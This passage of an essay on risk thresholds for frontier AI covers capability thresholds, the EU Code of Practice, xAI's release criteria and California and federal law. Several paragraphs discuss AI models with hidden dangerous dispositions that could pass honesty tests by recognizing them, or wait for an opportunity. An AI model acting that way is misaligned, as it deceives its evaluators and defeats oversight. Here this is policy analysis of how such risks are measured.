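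An example shows how a risk threshold becomes a capability threshold. Suppose society will accept an increase of at most 1 in 10,000 per year in the chance of a successful biological attack, and 20 groups attempt one each year. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 200,000. No experiment with volunteers could measure such a small difference, so experts would have to judge which model abilities would produce it. If there are really 200 groups, the acceptable increase per group is ten times smaller. The company can test whether a model reaches the resulting capability threshold without using any probabilities, but the threshold's accuracy depends on the estimates used to set it.

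Experts also disagree about how far the comparison with older industries holds. A later post on the OECD's AI website with the same main title, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describes a discussion at the AI Action Summit among AI experts and representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries. Some participants pointed out that AI systems change constantly, that there are few past incidents to learn from, and that a general-purpose system can cause harm in too many ways to estimate easily. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

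That reply is partly right. A young industry can adopt a number before it has a long record, as the British regulators did with their guess of a hundred types of failure. But they had statistics on aircraft accidents to start from, and later experience could show whether the resulting level of safety was acceptable. The FAA has kept the Concorde numbers because aircraft built under them have proved safe enough in service. Experience can't correct a threshold this way when the catastrophe must not happen even once.

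A more basic obstacle, according to Ziosi and colleagues, is that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their models, and methods for anticipating misuse are immature. A numerical limit also gives a company a reason not to look for more scenarios, since each one it adds raises its risk estimate.

### AI laws and company frameworks

At a summit in South Korea in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. The promise didn't commit them to a probability because, as Koessler and colleagues note, the companies could define these thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model.

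The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, meant to help developers comply with the AI Act, is more detailed but leaves the same choice open. Under its third commitment, developers of the most capable models estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate". Under the fourth, they decide in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable. They normally define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. The tiers may also include risk estimates or the model's propensities, and developers must leave a safety margin for uncertainty. If a developer finds a risk unacceptable, it can't simply proceed.

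The Code sets no maximum probability. Each developer writes its own criteria and justifies them to the EU's AI Office, so two developers could accept very different risks and both comply. Tiers must be measurable, which favors defining them by capabilities and misbehavior rates rather than by the estimated probability that a model has a hidden disposition, since nobody can measure such dispositions directly.

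At least one developer has published numerical rates as criteria for release. In its August 2025 risk management framework, xAI required that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a set of test prompts that pressure a model to lie. Outsiders with access to the prompts and the model could check both rates.

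A limit of 1 in 20 on answering restricted questions and a limit of 1 in 2 on lying in the MASK honesty test are both much weaker than a limit of 1 in 10,000 in ordinary use, and they measure something else. Fifty-nine refusals in a row would show with 95% confidence that a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions from the same source. MASK uses prompts designed to produce lies, so its rate can't be converted into a rate for ordinary conversations without data on how often users apply similar pressure. The MASK limit also serves as a criterion for the risk of losing control of a model, but a model with a dangerous hidden disposition could score well on an honesty test, especially if it recognized the test.

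American law uses words rather than numbers to set how probable a catastrophe must be. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The act gives no minimum probability. A court might consider a 1 in 10,000 chance of a thousand deaths material, because it amounts to an expected 0.1 deaths and the harm would be enormous, or it might consider the chance too remote.

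The act requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks, including the thresholds they use, and lets the state fine them for not following those frameworks. This makes a developer's voluntary rate cap enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to use words such as "low" instead of precise numbers.

A draft federal bill would set a different test. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had been circulating the bill in Congress, and that it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. "Imminent" describes how soon the harm would happen, not how likely it is. This standard is especially hard to apply to a hidden disposition, because the assistant may be waiting for an opportunity that could come next week or in two years. A government with a 10% credence in such a disposition, a thousand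 times the 1 in 10,000 in claim (c), would have strong grounds for concern but might still be unable to show that catastrophe was imminent.
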